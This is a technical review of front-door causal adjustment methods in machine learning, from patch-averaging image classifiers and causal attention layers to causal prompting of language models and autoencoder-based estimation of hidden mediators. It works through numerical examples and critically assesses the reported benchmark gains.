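Mao and colleagues argue that a network which has already learned about W from x′ gains nothing by learning it again from R, so with limited capacity it should use R for Z. This makes sense if both inputs come from the same image. But if x′ is a different image of the same class, the background of x is new evidence about the label, and a network that learns it from R reduces its loss.

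The consequences follow from a short calculation, which is new here and not from the paper. Two images drawn independently from the same class are independent given the label, so the best possible predictor for such training pairs satisfies

P(y | r, x′) ∝ P(y | r) P(y | x′) / P(y)

With two classes, x′ multiplies the odds by a factor that does not depend on r. Averaging over x′ therefore ranks photos from least to most like a waterbird in the same order as an ordinary classifier that uses R, so the shortcut still affects the ranking. Averaging can only move the cut-off between the classes.

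In an invented example, the classes are equally common, and water appears behind 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds. A landbird stands in front of water. Its shape favours "landbird" by 3 to 1 and its background favours "waterbird" by 9 to 1, so the ordinary classifier gives odds of 3 to 1 for "waterbird", or 75%. If the second image x′ reveals only its background, half of the second images raise these odds to 27 to 1 and the other half lower them to 1 to 3. The average probability of "waterbird" is 61%, so the answer is still wrong. A network that took only the shape from R would give "waterbird" 75% for half of the second images and 4% for the others. The average would be 39%, so the answer would be correct.

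So with same-class training, the method relies on the network falling short of the best fit in a helpful way. The bag of patches also prevents a worse outcome, in which the network ignores R and gives every photo the same average output at prediction time. This would happen if the network could recognise the bird in x′, because every x′ in training belongs to the correct class.

### Accuracy in the 2022 experiments

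Mao and colleagues compared standard training with their full method and with a single-pass version that uses one representation and one second image. The table shows accuracy on images that differ from the training data. The three ImageNet rows use SimCLR, a representation learned without labels.

| Test | Standard training | Single pass | Full average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 8.3% | 38.8% | 51.4% |
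| Waterbirds | 52.0% | 71.6% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet objects on changed backgrounds | 27.7% | 28.4% | 29.4% |
| Artistic renditions of ImageNet classes | 37.8% | 35.7% | 38.3% |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 27.4% | 24.9% | 29.5% |

The gains on the two artificial datasets are large, though accuracy on ordinary test images in the digit dataset fell from 99.5% to 82.9%. The gains on the ImageNet tests are small. Renditions and sketches had no separate validation set, so the paper reports the best accuracy on the test images, which makes those figures somewhat optimistic. A rival method that suppresses a network's most influential features did better on renditions with two of the three representations learned from labels.

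The single pass, without averaging, produced most of the improvement on the artificial datasets, with 30.5 of the 43.1 points gained on the digits and 19.6 of the 25.9 on Waterbirds. The rest is not clear evidence of causal adjustment. If the single pass uses a random second image, as the algorithm describes, that image can change the prediction, which is either 96% or 25% in the example above. Averaging removes this noise whether or not it removes any confounding.

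On Waterbirds the method scored 77.9%, slightly above the 76.9% for group DRO, which uses background labels to minimise the loss on the worst group. But *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 86.0% for group DRO with the same type of network, and 89.0% for its own method, which does not use group labels. The training set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but 77.9% was probably not close to the best achievable result.

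### Repainting images

Nguyen and colleagues use data from several known domains, such as photos and cartoons, and allow for hidden confounders within and across domains. Their mediator M is the image's "semantic information", which should capture everything in the image that always predicts the label and nothing else.

The paper gives the usual front-door conditions, although the main text misprints one that the supplement states correctly. It argues that full mediation holds because annotators might use only the semantic features, and that the mediator M has no hidden causes because a network computes it from the image alone. It does not discuss positivity.

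The difficult term is P(y | m, x′), which combines the content of one image with another image. They create this combination by repainting x in the style of x′. One version of the method, called FAST, passes both images through an encoder, which turns each into a stack of feature maps. It then rescales the maps of x to have the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those of x′:

new features = μ(x′) + σ(x′) × (features of x − μ(x)) / σ(x)

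A decoder turns the result back into a picture. A second version, FAFT, splits each image into spatial frequencies. It keeps the phases of x, which preserve edges and outlines, and mixes in the amplitudes of x′. A third, FAGT, uses both kinds of repainting. In each version, a classifier learns from a weighted average of its predictions for the original image and for repainted copies. It classifies new images using the same kind of average, with three style images from different training domains.

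The main test was PACS, which contains 9,991 photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. The researchers trained on three of these domains, tested on the fourth, and averaged the scores over the four possible test domains. With a small network, standard training scored 79.5% and FAGT 86.8%. The strongest competing method, CIRL, scored 86.3% in its own paper and 85.7% when Nguyen and colleagues reran it. With a larger network, FAGT scored 88.8%, below CIRL's published 90.1%. On two other benchmarks, FAGT scored 2.2 and 7.6 points higher than standard training but slightly lower than CIRL's published results.

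In an ablation on PACS, 5.3 of the 7.3 points of improvement came from using the repainted images as ordinary extra training data, with no causal formula. The model trained this way scored 84.8%. Using the formula in training added 0.1 points, and using it for prediction as well added another 1.9, bringing the score to 86.8%. Prediction with the formula averages over repainted copies of the test image, which could help simply because it makes an unfamiliar image look more like the training data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the method's success.

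The training procedure also does not estimate the term in the front-door formula. Each repainted picture keeps the label of x, whichever x′ supplied the style, so the classifier learns that x′ makes no difference. But in the formula, the dependence on x′ carries the information about the confounder. In the smoking example, the gap in cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers with the same amount of tar reflected the genotype.

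If repainting removed the style perfectly and left the content intact, the classifier would learn P(Y | M), the ordinary association between content and label. For people with tar in the smoking example, that probability is 0.796, whereas the causal one is 0.70. In the anti-causal direction, however, where the label causes the image, Zapzalka and Makar's theorem supports predicting with P(Y | M). The method is therefore easier to justify for anti-causal data, provided the shortcut is a matter of style. A cow's grassy background is only partly style, since repainting changes the colours but leaves the outlines of the field.

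Style transfer can also damage an image's content. Accuracy on PACS rose as Nguyen and colleagues increased the strength of the transfer to 0.8, then dropped at full strength, where the images visibly lost content. They cite Mao and colleagues' method but do not compare their own with it. Neither method seems to have been independently replicated.

### What the exact formula gives

Even if estimated without error, the front-door formula applied to a mediator computed from the image would be useless for prediction. The argument below is again new to this report, not taken from either paper.

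If the encoder is deterministic, so that M = g(X) for some function g, positivity fails because each image has only one encoding. For example, if 1,000 images have 1,000 different encodings, the formula requires P(y | m, x′) for a million pairs (m, x′). Only 1,000 of these pairs can occur, and P(y | m, x′) is undefined for the rest.

An analyst might drop the undefined terms and average over the images whose encoding is m, weighted by how common they are. This gives P(y | m), the ordinary prediction from the features, with no adjustment for confounding.

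Adding noise to the encoder, as a variational autoencoder does, makes all the pairs possible. Let M = g(X) + ε, where ε is random noise unrelated to anything else. Once the image is known, M reveals only ε, which has nothing to do with the label, so

P(y | m, x′) = P(y | x′)

The inner sum of the formula then becomes

Σₓ′ P(y | x′) P(x′) = P(y)

This no longer depends on m, so the outer average over m also gives P(y). The formula returns the base rate for every input. If 30% of the training photos are labeled "waterbird", every photo gets a 30% probability of being a waterbird.

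This answer is correct for the quantity that the formula measures. Fulcher and colleagues' work implies that the formula measures only the part of the image's effect that goes through M. Here that part is zero, because the annotators never saw M and so it has no effect on their labels. The true graph is M ← X → Y, in which the whole effect of the image bypasses M. The network's representation of the bird's shape is a different variable from the shape in the annotator's mind, even if the two agree closely.

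Nguyen and colleagues say that their method "simply reverts" to standard training if the mediator picks up spurious features. Their program may do this, since a repainted picture that keeps everything from the original is identical to it, but the formula becomes undefined or returns the base rate.

For Mao and colleagues, the problem already arises at the third step of the proof. If Z is a function of W, then z and w′ can occur together only when w′ produces z, and P(y | z, w′) is undefined for all other pairs. If Z instead varies for other reasons, because the same patches can form different shapes, then something else must cause the shape. The obvious candidate is the concept U, which also influences the label, and conditioning on W would not block the path Z ← U → Y. Avoiding both problems requires a source of variation in Z that is related to the label only through Z.

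### When selective prediction is plausible

Mao and colleagues can reply that selective prediction is an assumption about these missing pairs. A network produces an output for any r and x′, including pairs that never occur in the data. They describe the required output as the prediction a true labeller would make from the causal features of one image and the spurious features of the other. This can be written as P(y | do(z), w′), the distribution of labels if somebody changed the shape to z in images with spurious factors w′, which is meaningful even if z and w′ never occur together. Since changing the shape does not change W, averaging over w′ gives P(y | do(z)), and the theorem holds.

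This reply is logically sound, but the causal information then comes from the assumption. Two networks could fit the training data equally well but disagree about the unseen pairs, with nothing in the data to determine which was right. The architecture also avoids the base-rate result only by departing from the exact formula. The network has access to only part of x′, so R still provides some information about the label.

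Selective prediction is most plausible when small patches show the shortcut but not the object's identity. Digits on coloured backgrounds are close to ideal, because any patch of background shows the colour and few patches reveal the digit. Waterbirds is a reasonable case too, but patches can also show a bill or webbed feet, and the network may then average away these useful features as if they were spurious. Mao and colleagues offer heat maps as evidence that the method works as intended, with the patch branch responding to the background and the full model to the bird. These are selected examples, and heat maps do not establish what a network would predict for an unseen combination of bird and background.

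In Geirhos and colleagues' task with stars and moons, however, the shortcut was the position of the shape, and the method would tend to keep the shortcut and discard the shape. An unordered bag of patches contains no positions, so the network would have to read the position from R, where the averaging would not remove it. The points of a star would be visible in the patches, so the averaging would tend to remove their influence. The method would probably also fail on Lin and colleagues' digits whose colour determines the label, because it would treat colour as spurious.

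On the knee X-rays, one patch could show the black box and another of similar size could show the gap between the bones, so restricting the network to patches would not separate the two. Someone would have to know in advance that the gap matters and the box does not, and neither the images nor the diagnoses contain that information.

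## Attention and prompting methods based on front-door adjustment

Mao and colleagues average 2,560 network outputs to classify one image. A captioning system would have to repeat this averaging for every word it generates. Since 2020, several groups have instead approximated the front-door formula inside a network layer, so one pass is enough. Others apply the formula to language models by changing the prompt.

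*Deconfounded Image Captioning* (Yang, Zhang and Cai, 2020) proposed such a layer for captioning. The confounder is the dataset used to pre-train the network that extracts image features. It affects both the features and the words that a captioner learns to attach to them. For example, captions that mention a remote control usually mention a person too, so a captioner may add a person to a photo of a remote on a bed. Developers usually have the pre-trained network but not its data, so they cannot adjust for the dataset directly.

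### Moving the averages inside the softmax

Suppose a network computes a score g(m, x′) for each possible label from a mediator value m and an input x′, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The front-door formula is then

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(x′) softmax(g(m, x′))

The normalised weighted geometric mean approximation moves both averages inside the softmax:

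P(y | do(x)) ≈ softmax(Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(x′) g(m, x′))

If g is linear, the averages can move inside g as well:

P(y | do(x)) ≈ softmax(g(m̄, x̄))

Here m̄ is the average mediator given the current input, and x̄ is the average input. The network now needs only these two feature vectors and one pass.

The approximation gets its name because averaging scores before a softmax is the same as multiplying the probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescaling the result. This can differ a lot from an ordinary average. If half of the inputs x′ give a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.50, the ordinary average is 0.745, but the approximation gives 0.91. The error is often smaller, as in the smoking example, where the approximation gives cancer rates of 0.68 with smoking and 0.32 without, while the true rates are 0.66 and 0.34.

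The linear step has a drawback too. It assumes that x′ shifts the scores by the same amount whatever the mediator is, with no interaction between the two. In the captioning system, g is actually one of two standard nonlinear layers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and report that they still observed less bias and better captions.

### In-sample and cross-sample attention

The same three researchers and Guojun Qi then built the idea into a general-purpose layer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Vision-Language Tasks*, designed it to replace any attention layer. An attention layer compares a query vector with a set of key vectors, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the value vectors that belong to the keys. Causal attention does this twice:

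- **In-sample attention** takes its keys and values from the current input, such as 36 regions that an object detector finds in a photo. Its weights stand for P(m | x), and its output estimates m̄. This is ordinary attention.
- **Cross-sample attention** takes its keys and values from a dictionary that summarises the training set. K-means clustering sorts the features of all training examples into groups, and the centre of each group becomes a starting entry. The largest model had 500 entries for images and 500 for text. The output estimates x̄.

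The layer passes both outputs on to the rest of the network. Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an example in which training captions often mention a man with a snowboard, so a captioning model may output "man" without using the image features of the person. If the network receives those features together with features of a bike, a mirror or a brush from other photos, it has to use the person's features instead.

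This is a good argument for training on many combinations, but the layer's approximation averages the other photos' features before the rest of the network receives them. The network therefore gets the person plus a blend of dictionary entries, rather than a specific combination such as the person with a bike.

Later systems kept the two-part structure. *Cross-Modal Causal Relational Reasoning for Event-Level Visual Question Answering* (2022) uses it to answer questions about videos. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning*, use it for agents that follow written directions through buildings. They add the two averages together in intermediate layers, reasoning that unbiased features lead to unbiased predictions. But the front-door formula is for the distribution of labels, and several nonlinear layers separate those features from the labels, so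 the derivation no longer applies to the final output.

Two more recent systems also use front-door adjustment. *Bridge* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) detects objects in images from unfamiliar cameras, weather or artistic styles. *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicts personality scores from videos, using back-door adjustment for recorded attributes such as age and gender, and front-door adjustment for unrecorded ones such as mood.

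### Which average over X′?

The front-door formula's weights, P(x′), do not depend on the current input, so x̄ is the same vector for every photo. In an additive layer, the scores are

A m̄ + B x̄ + c

where A and B are weight matrices and c is the bias, a constant that every such layer has anyway. B x̄ is also a constant, so a different value of c could replace it. A layer with the correct average can therefore compute nothing that an ordinary layer acting on m̄ cannot.

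Yang and colleagues noticed this problem in 2020. Their captioner also has a dictionary of words, and they acknowledge in their supplement that the weights on these words should not depend on the caption so far. They made the weights depend on it anyway "to increase the representation power of the whole model", because the average would otherwise be a fixed vector.

None of the five systems uses the fixed average for X′:

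- The 2020 captioner weights its image dictionary by a context vector that summarises the words so far. The derivation treats this vector as a known common cause, which would justify averaging within each context. But the decoder also receives a summary of the current image, so the context is partly an effect of the image.
- Causal attention computes the query from the current input. The derivation in the supplement ends with the plain average, so the layer and the derivation disagree.
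- Wang and colleagues also compute the query from the current input, because they consider the exact averages intractable.
- Zhu and colleagues do the same and call direct estimation infeasible. Yet once the dictionary exists, averaging its entries by cluster size is easy.
- Hong and colleagues have no dictionary of other examples. Their layer reweights the current image's own features and projects them onto a smaller set of learned directions. The learned parameters may reflect the whole training set, but the result is still a filtered version of the current image.

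The smoking example shows why this matters. The log-odds of cancer in that example happen to be additive:

−1.52 + 1.84M + 1.19X′

Setting X′ to its population average of 0.5 gives the rates of 0.68 and 0.32 above. Setting X′ to each person's own smoking status gives 0.79 and 0.21, close to the confounded rates of 0.78 and 0.22. The exact formula likewise reduces to Σₘ P(m | x) P(y | m, x) = P(y | x) if all the weight goes to x′ = x. So the more weight the attention puts on dictionary entries that resemble the current input, the more of the confounding returns.

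Training creates a second problem, which would remain even if the average were correct. Front-door adjustment first fits P(y | m, x) to each person's actual M and X, then averages over X′. The attention systems average during training and fit the result to the observed labels. The 2020 captioner, for instance, maximises its estimate of P(Y | do(X)) for captions that people wrote. But the observed labels follow P(Y | X), so a sufficiently flexible network learns P(Y | X) instead of P(Y | do(X)).

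With X′ fixed at its average, a layer trained this way on the smoking data would give tar (M) a weight of 3.16 instead of 1.84, because the weight would absorb the effect of the genotype. The layer would then reproduce the confounded rates exactly. Restrictions on the network can keep it from fitting P(Y | X) closely, but the front-door argument doesn't imply that they push it towards the causal effect.

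In addition to these problems, the exact front-door formula is undefined or returns the base rate for any mediator computed from the image alone.

Wang and colleagues compared fixed and input-dependent averages, but only in the back-door part of their system. In unfamiliar buildings, the agent reached its goal 76.50% of the time without the back-door part and 75.22% of the time with fixed averages for both text and images. The fixed averages therefore did not help, as the argument about the bias term suggests. But input-dependent averages for both scored only 75.95%, while a mixture of the two kinds scored 77.82%. These results show no clear pattern, so little can be concluded from them.

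### Deconfounding or added capacity?

All five systems in the table improved on their baselines when the researchers added the front-door parts. CIDEr-D measures how closely captions match those written by people, and mean average precision measures the accuracy of object detection.

| System and measure | Without front-door parts | Partial version | With front-door parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2020 (CIDEr-D) | 125.3 | 126.5 (mediator only) | 127.6 |
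| Yang and colleagues, 2021 (CIDEr-D) | 128.5 | 129.8 (random starting dictionaries) | 131.7 |
| Wang and colleagues (success rate) | 75.27% | – | 76.50% |
| Hong and colleagues (mean average precision in fog) | 57.7 | 60.9 (projection only) | 61.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues (accuracy) | 0.9160 | – | 0.9211 |

In the 2020 captioner, each step also added trainable parameters. The module that averages over a dictionary has a trainable 1,000 by 10,000 matrix, so the supposed adjustment also adds ten million parameters. The mediator also draws on an outside database of facts.

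The bias measures are better evidence for the method. Adding the average over X′ raised CIDEr-D by less than 1%, but it cut a score for mentioning absent objects from 12.3 to 10.5 and raised the accuracy of gender words from 83% to 89%. Something in the module seems to reduce the errors it was meant to fix. But a larger captioner might also make fewer of these errors. The test photos also came from the same collection as the training photos, so a shortcut would have worked on both.

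The 2021 experiment comes closest to separating the two explanations. With random starting values, the dictionaries initially contained nothing from other photos, yet the layer still gained 1.3 of the 3.2 points. Parameter count alone does not explain the rest, because a larger version with separate parameters for the two kinds of attention scored only 130.6. Yang and colleagues think that clustering and shared parameters help by keeping the two outputs in the same representation space. This explanation relies on feature compatibility and would make sense even without a confounder.

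*Bridge* has a more relevant test, since its detector was trained on clear street scenes and tested in fog. But the projection alone produced 3.2 of the 3.9 points gained. Projecting features onto fewer directions compresses them, which can remove unreliable details without any causal reasoning. Hong and colleagues also built a version of Wang and colleagues' front-door module into their detector. The module improved results on two of five benchmarks and made them slightly worse on the other three. This suggests that the module is not a general remedy for confounding, although a rival group's re-implementation for a different task is not a fair trial of the original.

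Removing the front-door module from the personality model lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. On R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, the full model scored 0.5446 and a version without either causal module scored 0.5454.

A more informative control would keep the layer and its size but fill the dictionary with features from unrelated images and freeze them during training. The researchers could then test both versions on data where the shortcut is reversed. If the real dictionary did no better, the gain would have to come from the architecture.

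### The causal graph as a design guide

Researchers can defend these systems without claiming that they compute P(Y | do(X)). Yang and colleagues say the two adjustment formulas help them review earlier captioners and design effective new ones. Wang and colleagues offer their procedure as a "blueprint" for similar methods. On this view, researchers use the graph to decide what to build and run experiments to find out whether it works.

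The causal graph affected the design of the 2020 captioner. Some earlier systems used a scene graph, a network of objects and their relations, as an intermediate step. Yang and colleagues rejected scene graphs as a mediator because those systems learned to produce them from the pre-training data, so the confounder would influence the mediator. They instead used facts from ConceptNet, a database with entries such as "car at location road". They recognised that their choice of search words introduced a new confounder and adjusted for it.

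This is a reasonable way to design an architecture, and many useful ones have come from looser analogies. But it gives up the main attraction of front-door adjustment, a guarantee that covers confounders nobody has identified. The only remaining evidence is the benchmark results, which do not show which shortcuts the layer will handle.

The designs also don't always follow the front-door graph. In Zhu and colleagues' diagram, unrecorded factors such as mood affect both the video and the mediator, which violates a premise of the formula they use.

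### Chains of thought as mediators

A language model often writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Prompting*, treat this text as the mediator between the prompt X and the model's answer Y. Their U is a hidden concept or implicit line of reasoning that reflects biases in the model's training text. The method works without access to the model's internals:

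1. Ask the model for several chains of thought, with a setting that makes its outputs vary.
2. Convert the chains to vectors, cluster them, and keep the chain nearest the centre of each cluster. The cluster's share of all the chains estimates P(m | x).
3. For each chosen chain, find the training examples whose faulty reasoning resembles it most. Put these into a new prompt, together with their corrected reasoning and the original question.
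4. Ask the model several times to improve the chain and answer the question. The answers vote, with each cluster's votes weighted by its size.

The third step replaces the average over prompts. The method selects examples that resemble the current chain, so what the model receives depends on the current input, as in the attention systems. Corrected examples may also help simply by showing the model how to fix a common mistake.

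This problem probably does not involve confounding. A model's hidden concepts can influence its answer, but not what a user types. The user sets X by submitting a prompt, so the model's usual answers already follow P(Y | do(X)). If an irrelevant phrase makes the model answer wrongly, that error is part of the prompt's causal effect. Under the front-door assumptions, an exact calculation would therefore return the model's usual distribution of answers, including its mistakes.

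Full mediation is also implausible. The model can still read the prompt when it writes the answer, so the prompt can affect the answer without going through the stated reasoning. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that an answer need not follow from the chain of thought. They also observe that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong in the final step, a pattern that a direct effect of the prompt on the answer would produce. To fit the front-door criterion, they "ignore the edges between U and R", where R is the chain of thought.

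*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (2026) uses a shorter outline of the reasoning as the mediator. It treats the outline as a valid front-door variable in the standard case and uses conditional front-door adjustment where the standard criterion does not apply. A shorter text does not make full mediation more plausible, because it leaves more of the model's processing unstated.

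Unlike most mediation assumptions, full mediation by the chain of thought is easy to test. A researcher can keep the chain of thought fixed, change an irrelevant part of the prompt, and see whether the answer changes. A researcher could also enforce full mediation by giving the final step only the reasoning, without the question. This would stop misleading text in the prompt from affecting the answer directly, but the text could still affect it by distorting the reasoning. *Causal Prompting* keeps the original question in the final prompt, so the question can still affect the answer directly.

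The method did improve results on the models of the time. With LLaMA 3, accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 82.4% to 88.0%, compared with ordinary voting over several chains of thought. The most relevant test used datasets that other researchers had altered or written to mislead models:

| Task | Original data: voting | Original data: *Causal Prompting* | Misleading data: voting | Misleading data: *Causal Prompting* |
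|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment about one aspect of a review | 80.6% | 79.8% | 73.5% | 78.7% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 76.2% | 76.7% | 57.2% | 58.6% |
| Fact checking | 93.4% | 95.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% |

In the sentiment task, accuracy rose substantially on misleading data and fell slightly on the original data, as one would expect from a model that relies less on shortcuts. In the other two tasks, accuracy rose on both kinds of data, but models still did much worse on the misleading data. Extra attempts and corrected examples could explain these broader gains. They could perhaps also explain the sentiment results, if the examples happened to show the model how to ignore the misleading text.

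## Recovering a hidden mediator from proxy variables

Sometimes a mediator exists but nobody has measured it. A study of smoking may have no record of the tar in people's lungs, but it may have proxies, such as urine and sputum tests whose results reflect the tar. Unlike a mediator that a network computes from an image, tar varies for reasons other than smoking, so positivity can hold. Below, X is usually a yes-or-no treatment, Q stands for the proxies, and C stands for other measured variables, such as age.

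A proxy cannot simply replace the mediator in the front-door formula. In the smoking example, suppose a urine test for tar is correct 90% of the time, for smokers and non-smokers alike. Using the test result instead of tar gives an effect of 0.12 instead of 0.32. The estimate is smaller because smoking changes the probability of a positive test by 0.64, compared with 0.80 for tar, and the adjusted difference in cancer risk between positive and negative tests is 0.195, compared with 0.40 for tar.

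### FDVAE

A variational autoencoder, which Mao and colleagues used to compress images, can also compress a set of measurements into a few hidden, or latent, variables. The encoder network maps the measurements to a probability distribution over latent values, and the decoder network reconstructs the measurements from a value drawn from that distribution. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and uses the KL divergence to penalize differences between the encoder's distribution and a prior, the distribution the model assumes for the latent variables.

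Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Variational AutoEncoder and the Front Door Criterion*, used this technique to build FDVAE. Their graph has the front-door structure, but M is hidden. The proxies Q reflect M and also some background variables, which may affect X, Y, both or neither. The latent variable M̂ is supposed to stand for M alone. Training maximises

E[log p(Q | M̂) + log p(Y | M̂)] − KL[q(M̂ | Q, Y) ‖ p(M̂ | Q)]

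where q is the encoder and the last term is the prior. Two additional networks learn to predict X and Y from Q for new cases. The method then uses M̂ in the front-door formula, once for each value of X, and takes the difference.

This objective only weakly constrains M̂ to match the mediator M. The treatment X appears only in an additional network, so M̂ does not have to vary with X. A background variable that affects Y and is reflected in the proxies could satisfy the objective as well as M does. The encoder also receives Y, which depends on the hidden confounder U. If M̂ copies part of Y, it can therefore carry some information about U, which would violate the front-door assumptions.

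In simulations, M̂ nevertheless had a correlation of about 0.99 or more with the true mediator. Xu and colleagues generated 30 datasets at each of several sample sizes and measured the error as a percentage of the true effect. With 10,000 cases, the error stayed around 10% as they increased the influence of U on Y from zero to twice its original strength. They attribute the 10% error at zero, where there is no hidden confounding, to the limits of the autoencoder. In another test, M̂ had one dimension while the true mediator had between one and ten. The error was 7.6% when the dimensions matched and at most 12.7% when they did not.

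Most competing methods had errors of about 30%, or nearly 120% when they also adjusted for proxies of the mediator. But all of them relied on back-door adjustment, which cannot remove hidden confounding. The comparison therefore supports front-door adjustment on data that satisfy its assumptions, but provides little evidence about whether an autoencoder is the best way to apply it.

### Conditioning on measured variables

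Age may affect smoking, tar and cancer, which violates the ordinary front-door criterion. CFDiVAE, which Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Inference with Conditional Front-Door Adjustment and Identifiable Variational Autoencoder*, introduced as a successor to FDVAE, allows for this if age is among the measured variables C. The front-door premises then need to hold only among cases with the same values of C, as in the version that Jung relies on. The formula becomes

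P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | m, x′, c) P(x′ | c) P(m | x, c) P(c)

with the sum over all values of m, x′ and c. Xu and colleagues present the criterion as new, but Fulcher and colleagues had already adjusted for measured variables in this way.

The proxies in CFDiVAE reflect only the mediator. Researchers can tell them apart from C by timing, since they measure C before the treatment and the proxies after it. The method assumes at least three independent proxies with little noise. Training maximises

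E[log p(Q | M̂)] − KL[q(M̂ | X, C, Q) ‖ p(M̂ | X, C)]

M̂ is now computed partly from the treatment and no longer from the outcome, so it cannot pick up information about U from Y, as it could in FDVAE.

For continuous data, Xu and colleagues assume linear relationships and estimate the effect of X on Y in two steps. They first regress M̂ on X and C, which gives the effect of X on M̂ and a residual. U affects M only through X, so the residual is unrelated to U. They then regress Y on the residual to get the effect of M̂ on Y, and multiply the two effects.

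### Whether the data determine the latent variable

"Identifiable" has two meanings in this literature. An autoencoder is identifiable if the data determine its latent variables, up to certain transformations. A causal effect is identifiable if the data and the graph determine its value. Neither property implies the other. Even a perfectly recovered mediator gives the wrong total effect if part of the effect bypasses it.

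*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) explains why ordinary autoencoders are not identifiable. Suppose there are two latent variables with a standard Gaussian prior, so a plot of their values is a round cloud. Rotating the cloud changes the values for each case but not the overall distribution. A decoder can undo the rotation before it reconstructs the data, so both versions fit equally well, however much data there is. The paper proves that some such ambiguity exists whenever the prior is the same for every case.

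They solve this by letting the prior depend on another measured variable, such as time or a class label. The latent variables must be independent of each other given this extra variable, and different latent values must produce different noise-free outputs. With n latent variables whose distributions each have k changeable parameters, the proof also requires nk + 1 settings of the extra variable that change the parameters in sufficiently different ways. For example, two latent variables whose means and variances both change would need five settings.

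The data then determine the latent variables up to a linear transformation and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each one. Unless the latent variables are Gaussian and only their means change, further conditions usually remove the linear mixing, leaving only the order and scales unknown. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the result also covered discrete measurements, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for tests that come back positive or negative.

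CFDiVAE uses X and C as the extra variables. A binary treatment X has only two settings, so C has to supply the other settings needed for all but the simplest mediators. In the linear model that Xu and colleagues use for estimation, X and C change only the mean of M. With Gaussian noise, this is the exception described above, so if the learned mediator has several dimensions, each may be a linear mixture of the true dimensions.

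### Whether the data determine the effect

Such a mixture does not change the result of the front-door formula. If the learned mediator is g(M), where g is any one-to-one function, every value of M has a new label, but the probabilities of those values and of the outcomes that go with them stay the same. In the linear case, doubling the scale of M doubles the effect of X on it and halves its effect on Y. Xu and colleagues prove that any invertible linear transformation of M leaves the product of these two effects unchanged.

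Their proof does not cover the nonlinear rescalings that the identifiability theorem can also leave undetermined. These rescalings do not affect the general formula, but fitting a linear model to M³ instead of M can change the estimate. Transformations that are not one-to-one can do more harm. If M̂ gives the same value to different levels of M, it loses information about the mediator, and if it mixes M with noise or with a cause of Y, the estimate is generally biased.

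Bo, Mukherjee and Ghassami, in *MediEncoder*, reach a similar conclusion for a related problem, separating direct from indirect effects when there is no hidden confounding. The learned variables are good enough if the true mediator could be computed from them. They can therefore have more dimensions than the true mediator, but not too few to hold its information.

The data can even determine the effect when nobody can recover the mediator. Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators*, use two proxies. Given M, the proxy Q₁ must be unrelated to X and to the other proxy, Q₂. Given M and X, Q₂ must be unrelated to Y. The method looks for a "bridge function" h that satisfies

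E[Y | Q₂, X] = E[h(Q₁, X) | Q₂, X]

and then calculates the average outcome under X = x as

Σ h(q, x′) P(Q₁ = q | x) P(x′)

with the sum over q and x′. In the smoking example, suppose there are two tests, each 90% accurate, whose errors are independent. For smokers, h is 0.87 for a positive first test and 0.37 for a negative one. For non-smokers it is 0.63 and 0.13. Averaging over smoking gives 0.75 and 0.25, so the cancer rates are 0.82 × 0.75 + 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.66 if everybody smoked and 0.34 if nobody did. Both are correct, although we still do not know which people have tar in their lungs.

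This approach requires that a bridge function exists and that Q₂ varies enough with M to reflect every relevant difference in M. In simulations of the front-door model with one-dimensional variables, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with 4,000 cases and 94% with 8,000. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (Guo, Wen and Shpitser, 2026) instead uses proxies to allow for hidden confounders of the mediator, provided that those proxies are informative.

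### How well CFDiVAE works in simulations

Xu and colleagues again generated 30 datasets at each sample size. CFDiVAE's average error fell from 86% with 500 cases to 40% with 1,000, 9% with 2,000 and 2% with 20,000. Most back-door methods had errors of about 22% at every sample size, so they were more accurate than CFDiVAE with 500 and 1,000 cases. With 10,000 cases, CFDiVAE's error stayed around 3% as the influence of U on Y rose from zero to twice its original strength.

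Using the wrong number of latent dimensions increased the error more, at least when the number was too small. The table shows the average error with 20,000 cases.

| True dimensions of M | One learned dimension | Correct number | As many as proxy dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.9% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 14.8% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 7.4% | 5.3% |

When the model learned only one latent dimension but the true mediator had four or eight, the error was no lower with 20,000 cases than with 2,000. Xu and colleagues recommend using as many latent dimensions as there are proxy dimensions, which fits the principle that too many dimensions are safer than too few.

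An ordinary autoencoder whose prior did not depend on X or C had an error of 78% with 2,000 cases, compared with 9% for CFDiVAE. With 10,000 cases, the errors were 7% and 3%. Identifiability concerns what could be learned from unlimited data, so an advantage that shrinks as the data grow may have another cause, such as easier training. The ordinary autoencoder's 7% error also shows that an estimate can be close to the true effect without a guarantee that the latent variable is identifiable.

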